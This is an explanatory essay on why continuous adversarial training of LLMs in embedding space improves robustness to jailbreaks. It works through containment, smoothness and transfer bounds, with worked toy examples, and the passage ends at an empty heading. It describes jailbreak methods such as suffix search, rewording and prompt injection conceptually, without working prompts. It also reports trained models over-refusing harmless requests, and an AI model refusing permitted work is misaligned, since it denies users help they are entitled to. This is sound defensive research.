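# Why continuous perturbations in adversarial training improve robustness: the theories and their assumptions

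## Adversarial training with vectors instead of words

Continuous adversarial training (CAT) aims to make large language models harder to jailbreak, or trick into answering requests that their developers trained them to refuse. An algorithm converts a harmful request into the vectors of numbers on which the model computes, then shifts those vectors slightly in the direction that makes a harmful answer most likely. Training then adjusts the model so that it refuses the shifted request too. People who attack a deployed model can usually change only the text they send, not the vectors, so it is not obvious why training against shifted vectors should protect against altered text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) gives the most formal answer so far, a proof for a simplified version of the transformer, the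 type of neural network behind today's language models.

### Tokens, embeddings and the embedding matrix

Before a language model can process a sentence, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often with tens of thousands of entries. The model replaces each token with a vector, called the token's embedding, which it looks up in a table called the embedding matrix, $W^E$. The model learns the entries of this matrix during training, as it does its other weights.

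Take a vocabulary of three words, "tea", "coffee" and "lamp", with embeddings in two dimensions:

$$W^E = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 & -0.6 \\ 0 & 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each column of $W^E$ is the embedding of one word, and the second column, (0.8, 0.6), is the embedding of "coffee". We can represent "coffee" as the one-hot vector (0, 1, 0), which has a 1 in the word's own place and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying $W^E$ by this vector gives the second column, the same result as looking it up. Fu and Wang rely on this equivalence when they compare the embedding step of a real model with the linear map in their simplified one.

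All three embeddings have length 1. "Tea" and "coffee" are 0.63 apart, and "tea" and "lamp" are 1.79 apart. No other point in the plane corresponds to a word, but the layers that follow only do arithmetic, so they can also take a point such as (1.03, 0.04) as input. Someone typing text can reach only the three word points, while a training algorithm with access to the model's internals can use any point in the plane. Real models use hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but their vocabulary is still a finite set of points in a continuous space.

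### A minimum over a maximum

Adversarial training means training a model on the inputs, within some allowed set, on which it currently does worst. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it in what became the standard form, for image classifiers:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

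Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an input, y for the correct output, S for the set of allowed changes, $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over the data, and L for the loss, a number that is large when the model does badly. The inner maximum is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and finds the allowed change δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to lower the average of these worst losses. In practice the two alternate. An algorithm finds a δ that gives a high loss for each example in a batch, adds it to the example, and takes an ordinary training step on the changed examples.

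If the worst-case loss at an input is small, the loss is small for every change in S, including changes that were not used in training. This guarantee does not cover changes outside S.

The difficulty of finding the inner maximum depends on what S contains. If an attacker may append 20 tokens to a prompt and the vocabulary has 32,000 entries, there are about 10<sup>90</sup> possible suffixes. The attacker cannot move between them in small steps, because no word lies between "tea" and "coffee". A search over text has to propose replacement tokens and run the model on each candidate. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) report in *HarmBench* that their search took 20 minutes to produce one adversarial prompt for a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100, a data-centre processor. To make training with this search feasible, their R2D2 method keeps a pool of 180 adversarial prompts and improves a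 few of them by five search steps in each round, instead of starting afresh.

If S is a ball of vectors, the algorithm can follow gradients instead of searching. One forward pass through the model computes the loss, and one backward pass computes its gradient with respect to every coordinate of every embedding. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the algorithm takes a small step that way and repeats. If a step leads out of S, the algorithm moves back to the nearest point in S. This procedure, called projected gradient descent, may not find the true maximum, because the loss can have many peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence that a short run gets close enough, though it comes from image classifiers, not language models.

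Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, had already applied the idea to word embeddings to make text classifiers more accurate on ordinary text. They ruled it out as a defence because a perturbed embedding maps to no word and an attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer. Their control experiments show that the direction of the perturbation matters, since random perturbations helped less than adversarial ones in every comparison. They explain that in a space of many dimensions a random vector is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so it barely changes the loss.

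### The algorithm step by step

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) turned embedding perturbations into a defence against jailbreaks and gave CAT its name. Each harmful training example consists of a harmful prompt x, a harmful answer $y_{\text{harm}}$ that an attacker would want, and a safe answer $y_{\text{safe}}$, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that."

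The model first looks up the embeddings of the prompt, written $\mathcal{E}(x)$, one vector per token. The algorithm attaches a change $\delta_i$ to the i-th vector. In the version that Fu and Wang spell out, every change starts at zero. The algorithm then computes how the log-probability of the harmful answer responds to each $\delta_i$, calls that gradient $g_i$, and updates

$$\delta_i \;\leftarrow\; \Pi_{\epsilon}\!\left[\delta_i + \eta\,\frac{g_i}{\lVert g_i\rVert_2}\right]$$

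where η is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the projection. A change no longer than the perturbation radius ε stays as it is, and a longer one shrinks to length ε without turning. Fu and Wang use ten steps of size 0.01 and a radius of 0.05. Ten steps in a straight line would cover twice the radius, so the projection is often what stops the attack.

In the toy vocabulary, suppose the prompt is "tea" and the gradient points along (0.6, 0.8) at every step. After five steps the change is (0.03, 0.04), which has length 0.05. A sixth step would increase the length to 0.06, so the projection shortens the change back to 0.05. The embedding of "tea" ends at (1.03, 0.04), the empty point from before. In a real model the gradient changes direction from step to step, partly because the vectors of all the other tokens also move.

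Implementations differ in detail. Xhonneux and colleagues step along the sign of the gradient, which moves each coordinate by the same amount. They set the radius as a fraction, called the relative radius, of the average length of the model's embeddings. The fraction is 0.05 for Mistral-7B and Llama2-7B and 0.075 for Zephyr-7B. (For two smaller models, Gemma and Phi-3-Mini, their main text gives 0.1 but their table of CAT settings gives 0.3.) A fixed radius would not be comparable between models, because their embeddings differ in length. Miyato and colleagues had noticed a related problem in which a model makes perturbations of a fixed size harmless by learning very long embeddings, so they normalised the embeddings. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, a 2026 experiment on the small model GPT-2, recomputes the average length in every batch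 and starts each attack from a random point instead of zero.

Once the algorithm has its final perturbation δ*, it updates the weights to reduce the following loss:

$$-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y_{\text{safe}}\mid \mathcal{E}(x)+\delta^*) - \log p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid \mathcal{E}(x)+\delta^*)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)\big]$$

The "toward" term, which contains $y_{\text{safe}}$, falls as the refusal becomes more likely, and the "away" term, which contains $y_{\text{harm}}$, falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely. Both use the perturbed prompt. The utility term keeps the model useful by training it on unperturbed ordinary questions $x_u$ with good answers $y_u$. Without this term, a model can lower the loss by refusing everything. A batch in Fu and Wang's experiments holds 56 ordinary examples and 8 harmful ones. The weight α is 0.5. After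 the model's weights change, the old perturbations are no longer the worst ones, so the algorithm computes new ones for the next batch.

All three terms come from Mazeika and colleagues, but CAT changes the away term. The original was $-\log(1-p)$, which levels off at zero once the harmful answer is improbable. The CAT version is $\log p$, which has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing it long after the harmful answer's probability is negligible. Xhonneux and colleagues tried the older form and found a worse balance between safety and usefulness. With the new form, the away term tended to dominate, and models stopped answering harmless requests, so they clamp the toward and away terms below set thresholds. Fu and Wang found that the original thresholds still reduced answer quality too much. On Vicuna-7B, a score for the quality of ordinary answers fell from 76.86% before training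 to 23.60% with the original thresholds and 36.66% with looser ones.

In the min-max formula, the attack maximizes the same loss that training minimizes. CAT departs from this in a way that matters for the theory, because its attack raises only the probability of one particular harmful answer, while its training loss also includes the probability of the refusal. The δ* that makes the harmful answer most likely may not be the one that makes the refusal least likely. Xhonneux and colleagues considered computing a separate attack for each term of the loss but left it for later because of the extra computation.

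Later methods keep this basic procedure. For example, *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to the prompts with the highest adversarial loss but leaves the search for δ* unchanged.

### What the vectors save

CAT was originally meant to reduce the computation that adversarial training takes. Xhonneux and colleagues counted forward and backward passes through the model for R2D2, CAT and CAPO. CAPO is their variant of CAT that needs no ordinary training examples, because its loss ties the model to its original behaviour.

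| | R2D2 (text) | CAT (vectors) | CAPO (vectors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward / backward passes per adversarial example | 2,565 / 5 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Passes in the whole training run | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |
| Seconds per weight update (one A100) | 1,567.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

One adversarial example thus takes 128.5 times less computation with vectors. For the whole training run, Xhonneux and colleagues report that computation falls by a factor of at least 299. That figure compares R2D2 with CAPO; the same counts give a factor of about 708 for CAT. Both ratios assume 2,000 training iterations for R2D2, but Mazeika and colleagues report 500 steps, which would reduce the ratios to about 75 and 177.

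The gap in dollar cost is smaller still. *MixAT* (2025), which introduces a method that trains on both text and vector attacks, estimates that training Zephyr-7B costs $192 with R2D2 (16 hours on eight A100s) and $20 with CAT (under seven hours on two A100s). This roughly tenfold saving is still enough to explain why most later work on adversarial training for language models starts from vector attacks.

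### The puzzle

CAT's low compute requirements do not explain why it works. During training, the model sees harmful prompts in their original wording, with no added suffix and with every vector slightly displaced. The discrete attacks it later faces can only replace, insert or append tokens or reword the prompt, so every vector in an attacked prompt is a column of the embedding matrix. *MixAT* points out that the perturbed embeddings used in training generally do not correspond to any tokens.

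Small shifts also don't amount to hidden word changes. In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) converted each perturbed embedding back to the nearest token in the vocabulary and recovered the original token at every position, on all six of their tasks. Their shifts were probably smaller than those in CAT, because they limited the total shift across the whole prompt instead of limiting each token's shift separately.

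Xhonneux and colleagues nevertheless found that CAT raised average robustness to discrete attacks in every model they trained. But *SecPO* (2026) reports that against prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads, none of six configurations of embedding perturbation improved on training with a fixed set of text attacks. An explanation of CAT should therefore also cover when to expect a benefit.

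Researchers have offered four kinds of explanation. In containment arguments, the ball of radius ε around a prompt's embeddings includes the embeddings of altered prompts, so the min-max guarantee covers them. Smoothness arguments don't rely on this inclusion. If training makes the model's output change slowly as its input vectors move, then swapping a word should change the output less too. Fu and Wang prove, for a model simple enough to calculate exactly, that training with a larger radius lowers an upper bound on the model's error when an attacker alters the original inputs. Researchers who study the internals of trained models look for a feature that both shifted vectors and jailbreak texts disturb, so that protecting it against one protects it against the other.

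## When a ball of vectors contains the possible word changes

Containment arguments give guarantees for some text classifiers by showing that the training region includes every text an attacker could write. They do not explain CAT, because the ball around each embedding is too small to contain the embeddings of other words.

### The proof and its conditions

Let $A(x)$ be the set of vector sequences that an attacker can produce by making permitted changes to the text x, and let $B(x)$ be the region that training covers. If $B(x)$ contains $A(x)$, and if the loss is at most c everywhere in $B(x)$, then

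$$\max_{z \in A(x)} L(\theta, z, y) \;\le\; \max_{z \in B(x)} L(\theta, z, y) \;\le\; c$$

The first inequality holds because the maximum over $B(x)$ includes every point of $A(x)$. The second is the assumption about $c$. The proof assumes nothing about the model's architecture or about how smoothly its output changes.

Both conditions are demanding. All of $A(x)$ must lie inside $B(x)$, since a permitted text outside the region could have any loss. And c must be an upper limit on the loss throughout $B(x)$. Projected gradient descent does not provide such a limit because it can miss the maximum, so a proof needs a calculation that guarantees the loss cannot exceed c.

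A high loss somewhere in $B(x)$ does not show that the model gets any real text wrong, because the point with high loss may not correspond to any text. Making $B(x)$ larger than it needs to be to contain the word changes therefore makes training harder without improving the guarantee. The conditions also apply to one input at a time, so each new text needs its own check.

### Boxes around synonyms

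Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, met both conditions for text classifiers. In one task, a model labels IMDB movie reviews as positive or negative. An attacker may replace any or all of the words in a review, each with one of up to eight near-synonyms. The median review has 10<sup>31</sup> possible variants, far too many to check one by one.

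Their region $B(x)$ consists of one box per word. It is the smallest box, with sides parallel to the axes, that holds the vectors of the word and all its permitted replacements:

$$\ell_j = \min_{w} \phi(w)_j, \qquad u_j = \max_{w} \phi(w)_j$$

Here w runs over the word and its replacements, and $\phi(w)_j$ is the j-th coordinate of w's vector. Interval bound propagation then computes lower and upper limits for each layer of the network from the limits for the layer before it. For a weighted sum, for example, the upper limit is calculated from the upper limits of the inputs with positive weights and the lower limits of those with negative weights. The last step gives an upper limit on the loss, which serves as c.

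In the toy vocabulary, if an attacker may replace "tea", at (1, 0), with "coffee", at (0.8, 0.6), the box runs from 0.8 to 1 in the first coordinate and from 0 to 0.6 in the second. A classifier that adds the two coordinates gives "tea" a score of 1 and "coffee" a score of 1.4. The upper limit for the box is 1.6, reached at the corner (1, 0.6), where there is no word. If scores above 1.5 led to a wrong answer, the classifier would be right on both words, but the upper limit would be too high to prove it.

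To tighten such limits, Jia and colleagues trained on a weighted mix of the ordinary loss and its upper limit. They also let training transform the word vectors, which made the boxes smaller. Without that step, they could prove robustness for at most 52.2% of their development reviews.

Their best IMDB model was a convolutional network. They proved that it classifies 74.2% of 1,000 test reviews correctly under every permitted combination of replacements. An automated search for damaging replacements left its accuracy at 75.0%, so its true accuracy under the worst replacements lies between those two numbers. The same search reduced a normally trained network's accuracy to 7.9%. The robust training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied a similar calculation to replaced characters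 as well as synonyms.

The method did not work on large models. Each layer's limits are wider than necessary, and the next layer widens them further. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), the interval between the limits grows exponentially with depth and becomes too loose to use on BERT, a transformer that is small by today's standards. The paper used a different method to prove robustness for 76.45% of IMDB reviews.

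### Convex hulls

A tighter region than the box is the convex hull of a word's synonyms, the smallest region that contains all their vectors and every straight line between its own points. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, trained classifiers on it. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of the synonyms' vectors:

$$\hat v = \sum_{j} w_j\, v_j, \qquad w_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

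For "tea" and "coffee", the hull is the line segment between the two points. Along the segment, the sum of the coordinates runs from 1, the score of "tea", to 1.4, the score of "coffee". A ball around "tea" needs a radius of 0.63 to include "coffee", and inside that ball the sum runs from 0.11 to 1.89.

Dong and colleagues search for the worst weights $w_j$ by following gradients, with a penalty that pushes the search toward a single synonym and away from blends that correspond to no word. The hull satisfies the inclusion condition by construction, but the search gives no upper limit on the loss. Their evidence is therefore accuracy under attack, not proof. For an LSTM (an older type of network that reads text in order) on IMDB, they report:

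| Region used in training | Accuracy under a search attack |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 1.0% |
| Ball | 20.1% |
| Box, with interval bounds | 64.7% |
| Convex hull | 79.0% |

The ball is the closest of these to CAT, and it did worst of the three defences, even though Dong and colleagues tried radii from 0.1 to 1 and kept the best result. The shape of the region may not be the whole reason, because training on the hull also adjusts the vectors of all the synonyms together, while training on the ball does not. Most of the protection from hull training was already in the word vectors. When Dong and colleagues used the finished vectors in an LSTM with no other defence, it reached 73.4%, against 7.9% with standard vectors.

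Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, tested both conditions of the proof by removing each in turn. Their classifier averages its predictions over random points in the hull around each input word. If an attacker has replaced "film" with "movie", those points surround "movie", and some fall outside the hull around "film". Zhou and colleagues therefore train on a larger hull that also includes the synonyms of each synonym. On IMDB, this model kept 75.4% accuracy under their strongest attack. Accuracy fell by 45.0 percentage points when they trained on the smaller hull, and by 34.6 points when they kept the larger hull but used random points instead of searching for bad ones. These results come from one dataset and the paper proves no guarantee, but both losses are large and consistent with the containment argument.

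### How far apart tokens are

CAT perturbs each prompt token's embedding within a ball whose radius is about 0.05 to 0.1 times the average embedding length. The distances between the columns of the embedding matrix determine whether that ball contains any other token.

A rough calculation shows what to expect. If two embeddings both have length r and the cosine of the angle between them is c, the distance between them is

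$$r\sqrt{2 - 2c}$$

For this distance to be within 0.1r, the cosine has to be at least 0.995, which means an angle of less than 6 degrees. For a radius of 0.05r, the angle has to be less than 3 degrees, and even for 0.3r, the larger of the two figures that Xhonneux and colleagues give for Gemma and Phi-3-Mini, it has to be less than about 17 degrees. Two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so tokens with random embeddings would be about 1.4r apart, or 14 to 28 times the usual radius. Embeddings of related words are closer than that, so whether the ball contains them has to be measured.

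*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured the distance from each of the 30,522 tokens of BERT-tiny, a very small transformer, to its nearest neighbour, defining distance as the largest difference in any single coordinate. The smallest distance was 0.030, the median was 0.106, and 90% of tokens had no neighbour closer than 0.072. Straight-line distance is never smaller than the largest difference in one coordinate, so for at least 90% of BERT-tiny's tokens, a ball of radius 0.05 around the token, the value that Fu and Wang use, would contain no other token. Embeddings differ in length between models, so this result does not transfer directly to the models that Fu and Wang trained.

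*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) plots a histogram of the distances between token embeddings in larger models. Many of the close pairs are near-duplicates, such as "hi" with and without a space in front, which most tokenizers treat as separate tokens. Others are punctuation marks and special tokens. Chen and colleagues conclude that only a small fraction of substitutions are too small to affect the output much.

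Neither work counts the tokens within CAT's own radius in a model trained with CAT. Anyone with the model's weights could settle the question in minutes by counting them. Most likely, nearly every ball contains only its own token, and the exceptions contain near-duplicates, such as "hi" with and without a space in front. An attacker gains very little from swapping those. This also fits the finding of Liu and colleagues that their perturbed embeddings all stayed nearest to the original tokens.

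The condition on c also fails, because CAT relies on projected gradient descent. Even a proven limit on the probability of the harmful answer that CAT's attack targets would not limit the probability of a harmful answer in different words.

### A bound based on noise in the weights

Chen and colleagues also offer a bound for word changes that doesn't involve adversarial training. They add random Gaussian noise to all a model's weights and find that benchmark scores barely change until the noise reaches a certain size, then collapse. They call the stable region a basin and describe its width by σ, the standard deviation of noise the model can tolerate.

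The link to word changes is that a model sees a token only through its embedding. Replacing one token with another changes a vector at the first layer, and altering the embedding matrix could produce the same vector. Chen and colleagues can therefore treat a word change as a weight change, and apply a known theorem about functions averaged over Gaussian noise. Let $\bar S(x)$ be a safety score between 0 and 1 for the prompt x, averaged over the noise. If x′ is the prompt after k token substitutions, then

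$$\bar S(x') \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\big(\bar S(x)\big) - \frac{D}{\sigma}\right), \qquad D = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \big\lVert W^E e_i - W^E e_i' \big\rVert_2^2}$$

where $e_i$ and $e_i'$ are the one-hot vectors of the old and new tokens, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. D is the combined length of all the embedding changes. The bound weakens as D grows and strengthens as the basin widens.

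If the average score starts at 0.9 and anything above 0.5 counts as safe, the bound guarantees safety while D is below 1.28σ, because $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28. Chen and colleagues use σ = 0.003 for the safety of Qwen2.5-7B in their main text, which allows a D of about 0.004. Their appendix gives 0.03 for what appears to be the same value, which allows about 0.04. If 20 tokens change by equal amounts, each embedding can move by only 0.0009 or 0.009, depending on which σ is right. Fu and Wang's version of CAT lets every embedding move by 0.05. The bound therefore probably covers even fewer real substitutions than CAT's ball, though the comparison is loose because embedding lengths vary between models.

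Chen and colleagues call this analysis heuristic. One gap is that a change to the embedding matrix affects a token everywhere it occurs in the prompt, while an attacker can replace one occurrence and leave the others. Another is that the bound applies to a model with noise in its weights, not to the model people normally use. Chen and colleagues also exclude attacks that change how the tokenizer splits the text, such as random capitalisation, because these shift the embeddings too far.

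### Appended tokens and rewording

Even a ball large enough to contain other tokens would not contain the most common jailbreaks, which append tokens to the prompt. A prompt of n tokens becomes a matrix with n columns, and CAT shifts each column by at most ε. Appending m tokens produces a matrix with n + m columns, and shifting the existing columns cannot add new ones, however large ε is.

Rewording usually changes the number of tokens as well. Even when it does not, it can shift words to new positions. If someone adds a word at the start of a prompt and deletes one at the end, the length stays the same, but every remaining word moves one place to the right, so each column now holds the embedding of the word that used to precede it. The distance between the embeddings of unrelated words is many times CAT's radius, so this small edit is a large change at every position and falls outside the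 ball.

If we added m spare tokens to each training prompt and increased the radius until the ball around every token covered the whole vocabulary, the region would include all suffixes of up to m tokens and most rewordings. But it would also include harmless requests, and a model trained to refuse everything in the region would refuse those too. There may be no useful intermediate radius, because unrelated tokens all lie at similar distances from one another, so a ball that contains one of them will contain many.

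Jia and colleagues met a milder form of this problem when they considered giving the same vector to all words connected by a chain of synonyms. Of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary, 19,122 would have shared a single vector, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", which a model must tell apart to classify reviews. The synonym methods work because someone first lists the replacements that preserve meaning and then builds a region around only those, but nobody has a comparable list of all the ways to phrase a harmful request.

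### Why a greater choice of vectors is not enough

Another argument for CAT is that an attacker who can choose any vector has far more options than one who must choose a token. Picking one of 32,000 tokens takes about 15 bits, while specifying a vector with 4,096 coordinates, stored at 16 bits each, takes 65,536 bits. If the vectors can go anywhere, they include every possible token substitution, so the worst vector is at least as bad as the worst token in the same position.

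CAT restricts the vectors to a small ball, so the argument no longer holds. The ball contains far more points than the vocabulary, but it may not contain the vectors of the replacement words. For example, the loss could be zero within a distance of 0.1 from "tea" and one everywhere else. Every vector in a ball of radius 0.1 around "tea" would then give zero loss, but replacing "tea" with "coffee", which lies outside the ball, would give the highest possible loss.

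An attack within a ball can also shift every position in the text at once, while a single substitution changes only one. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) points out this advantage in a study of a different type of language model. However, the combined length of the shifts grows slowly with the number of tokens. If each of n embeddings of length r moves by 0.1r, the combined length is $0.1r\sqrt{n}$, which equals one substitution between perpendicular embeddings at 200 tokens. With a relative radius of 0.05, it takes 800 tokens. Many of the harmful requests used in training are a single sentence, which is usually much shorter than either.

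Many small shifts in well-chosen directions could still raise the loss as much as one substitution does. The two attacks would then be equally strong against a model that hasn't been trained against either, but training against one might not protect against the other, because they could succeed for different reasons. To conclude anything about "coffee" from the losses close to "tea", we need to know how quickly the loss can rise between them, and that requires an assumption about how smooth the model is.

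## Arguments from smoothness and from the distribution of prompts

Training on perturbations within a small ball around each training prompt's embeddings flattens the loss there, so small changes to the embeddings affect the loss less. But the embeddings of replacement words lie many times farther away than the ball's radius, and no theorem shows that the loss stays flat that far out without assuming something about how the model behaves in between. Arguments from the distribution of prompts start from a different weakness: a training set contains only a few of the ways to phrase a harmful request.

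### How a small ball becomes a penalty on slope

Let g be the gradient of the loss L at an embedding x. For a small change δ, the loss is roughly linear:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g\cdot\delta$$

The product g·δ equals the length of g times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. Among all changes no longer than ε, it is largest when δ has length ε and points along g. Therefore

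$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta) \;\approx\; L(x) + \epsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_2$$

Minimising the worst-case loss thus amounts to minimising the ordinary loss plus a penalty on its slope. In CAT each token is perturbed within its own ball, so the penalty is ε times the sum of the gradient lengths over all tokens. *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (2020) gives the same derivation for other ways of measuring the size of δ. For instance, if each coordinate may move by up to ε, the penalty is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's coordinates. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) shows that training on an equal mix of ordinary and perturbed inputs halves the penalty.

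Xie and Huo (2024), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation*, prove that the average error of this approximation over the data shrinks faster than ε as ε goes to zero. They assume that the loss is differentiable, that its gradient is uniformly continuous (points within some fixed distance of each other have similar gradients, wherever they are) and that the average length of the gradient is finite. The result only describes the limit, so it does not establish whether 0.05 is small enough for a particular model.

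Suppose, for example, that the loss at the point (a, b) in the toy vocabulary is $s^4$, where s = 0.6a + 0.8b. At "tea", s is 0.6, the loss is 0.130 and the gradient has length 0.864. With a radius of 0.05, the formula gives a worst-case loss of 0.130 + 0.05 × 0.864 = 0.173. The true worst case is 0.179, at the point (1.03, 0.04). With a radius of 0.3, the formula gives 0.389 but the true value is 0.656, because the loss gets steeper along the way. If training halved the slope at "tea" without changing the loss there, the predicted worst case for the smaller radius would drop to 0.151.

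The slope penalty only approximates what CAT minimises, because a language model's loss is not exactly linear within CAT's ball. If it were, a single step of length ε would reach the maximum.

CAT's separate attack target complicates the derivation further. Let $g_h$ and $g_s$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the harmful answer and the refusal. The attack follows $g_h$, so for one token the two harmful-prompt terms of the loss become approximately

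$$\underbrace{\log p(y_{\text{harm}}) + \epsilon\lVert g_h\rVert_2}_{\text{away}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{-\log p(y_{\text{safe}}) - \epsilon\,\frac{g_s\cdot g_h}{\lVert g_h\rVert_2}}_{\text{toward}}$$

The away term contains the slope penalty described earlier. The toward term falls when moving a prompt in the direction that makes the harmful answer more likely also makes the refusal more likely, so it does not reward flatness. CAT therefore trains a model to refuse more firmly as a prompt moves toward harmful compliance, which may matter as much for robustness as a flat loss does.

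### From slope to word changes

A function has Lipschitz constant K if changing its input by a distance d never changes its output by more than Kd. If this holds along the whole line between two tokens' embeddings, swapping one token for the other changes the loss by at most

$$K\,\lVert W^E e - W^E e'\rVert_2$$

where e and e′ are the tokens' one-hot vectors. Unlike containment, this argument does not require the new token to lie inside the training ball.

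*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) gave the first formal guarantees of a related kind, a minimum distance that a given input must move before the classifier's decision changes. If the correct class leads by a margin m, and the margin has Lipschitz constant K near the input, that distance is at least m/K. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) extended the guarantee to networks with discontinuous gradients. Both guarantees require K to hold throughout the region the attacker can reach.

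CAT influences the slope only near its training prompts. In the example, the steepest slope within 0.05 of "tea" is 1.10. If the slope never exceeded that on the way to "coffee", 0.63 away, the loss at "coffee" could be at most 0.82. It is 0.85, because the slope rises to 3.54 by "coffee". A Lipschitz constant of 3.54 holds along the whole line, but it only guarantees a loss below 2.37, which is too loose to be useful.

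If the gradient changes by at most H per unit of distance, a swap over a distance d raises the loss by at most $\lVert g\rVert_2\, d + \tfrac12 H d^2$. The second term grows with the square of the distance, so for a swap 28 radii away, which is typical for unrelated tokens at a relative radius of 0.05, it is 784 times as large as at one radius. CAT's loss does not limit H over that distance.

A model also should not be flat everywhere. "How do I kill a process?" and "How do I kill a person?" differ by one word, and a useful model answers the first and refuses the second. Its probability of refusing must therefore rise from near zero to near one somewhere between the two embeddings. A model so flat that no one-word change affected its response would either answer both questions or refuse both. Smoothness can only help against changes that preserve the harmful meaning, and the distance between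 embeddings is at best a rough guide to whether the meaning has changed.

This does not rule out smooth and accurate classifiers. According to *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018), when inputs with different labels are far enough apart, a function with a low Lipschitz constant can separate them and tolerate sizeable changes. Finding such a function is hard in practice, since the training methods of the time fitted even their training data poorly when they limited the constant.

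### A bound for attacks that training did not use

In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) ask when training against one attack protects against a stronger one. Let S(x) be the set of inputs the training attack can reach from x, and let T(x) be the set the real attacker can reach, which is larger and contains S(x). For CAT, S(x) would be the ball of shifted embeddings, and T(x) would be that ball plus the embeddings of every altered prompt.

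They split the model into a feature extractor h and a classifier that acts on the features. The variation of h over a set N is the greatest distance between the features of any two inputs in N(x), averaged over the data:

$$V(h,N) = \mathbb{E}_x \max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)} \lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2$$

Let $R_S$ and $R_T$ be the average worst-case losses under the two attacks, and let $K_\ell$ and $K_g$ be Lipschitz constants of the loss and the classifier. Then

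$$R_T - R_S \;\le\; K_\ell K_g\, V(h,T)$$

The bound follows from comparing the worst input in S(x) with the worst input in T(x). Both lie in T(x), so their features are no further apart than the maximum in the definition. The Lipschitz constants convert that distance into a limit on the difference in loss, and averaging over the data gives the bound.

The right-hand side still depends on the unknown attack. To replace V(h,T) with something measurable during training, Dai and colleagues assume that there is an expansion function s with

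$$V(h,T) \le s\big(V(h,S)\big)$$

for every feature extractor that the model could learn. The function must increase, and must approach zero as its input does, so that making the features stable under the training attack also makes them stable under the new one.

The whole argument depends on this condition. It holds exactly for a linear feature extractor and a larger ball of the same shape, because a ball with 28 times the radius has 28 times the variation. Dai and colleagues prove that a linear expansion function also exists for some balls of different shapes, provided the extractor is linear and does not stretch some directions far more than others. The condition fails if S(x) contains only x, since V(h,S) is then always zero. It would also fail for models flexible enough to be constant inside every training ball but change outside. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know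 whether an expansion function exists for neural networks, and that the bound can be loose.

Their image experiments give some support. Across 315 saved versions of an image classifier, the variation under the larger attack stayed below a straight line with a fairly small slope. All of those versions came from adversarial training, so the result does not show that the same would hold for every network.

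The results are less encouraging for ordinary adversarial training, the closest analogue of CAT, where robustness can carry over to one new attack but not to another, even in the same model. One classifier kept 66.65% accuracy under the attack it had trained on, but only 0.76% when the attacker could also warp the image slightly. Recolouring the image did almost no extra damage. When Dai and colleagues added a penalty on variation during training, accuracy with warping rose to 34.40%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 88.49% to 85.21%.

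Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) remove the requirement that the new attack contain the old one in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. They bound the difference between the losses under the two attacks by a constant times the sum of how far each attack can move the model's outputs, plus a term for the finite sample. Applying this bound to CAT would require knowing how far a rewritten prompt can move a language model's outputs, which is most of what we want to find out.

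### Giving difficult prompts more weight

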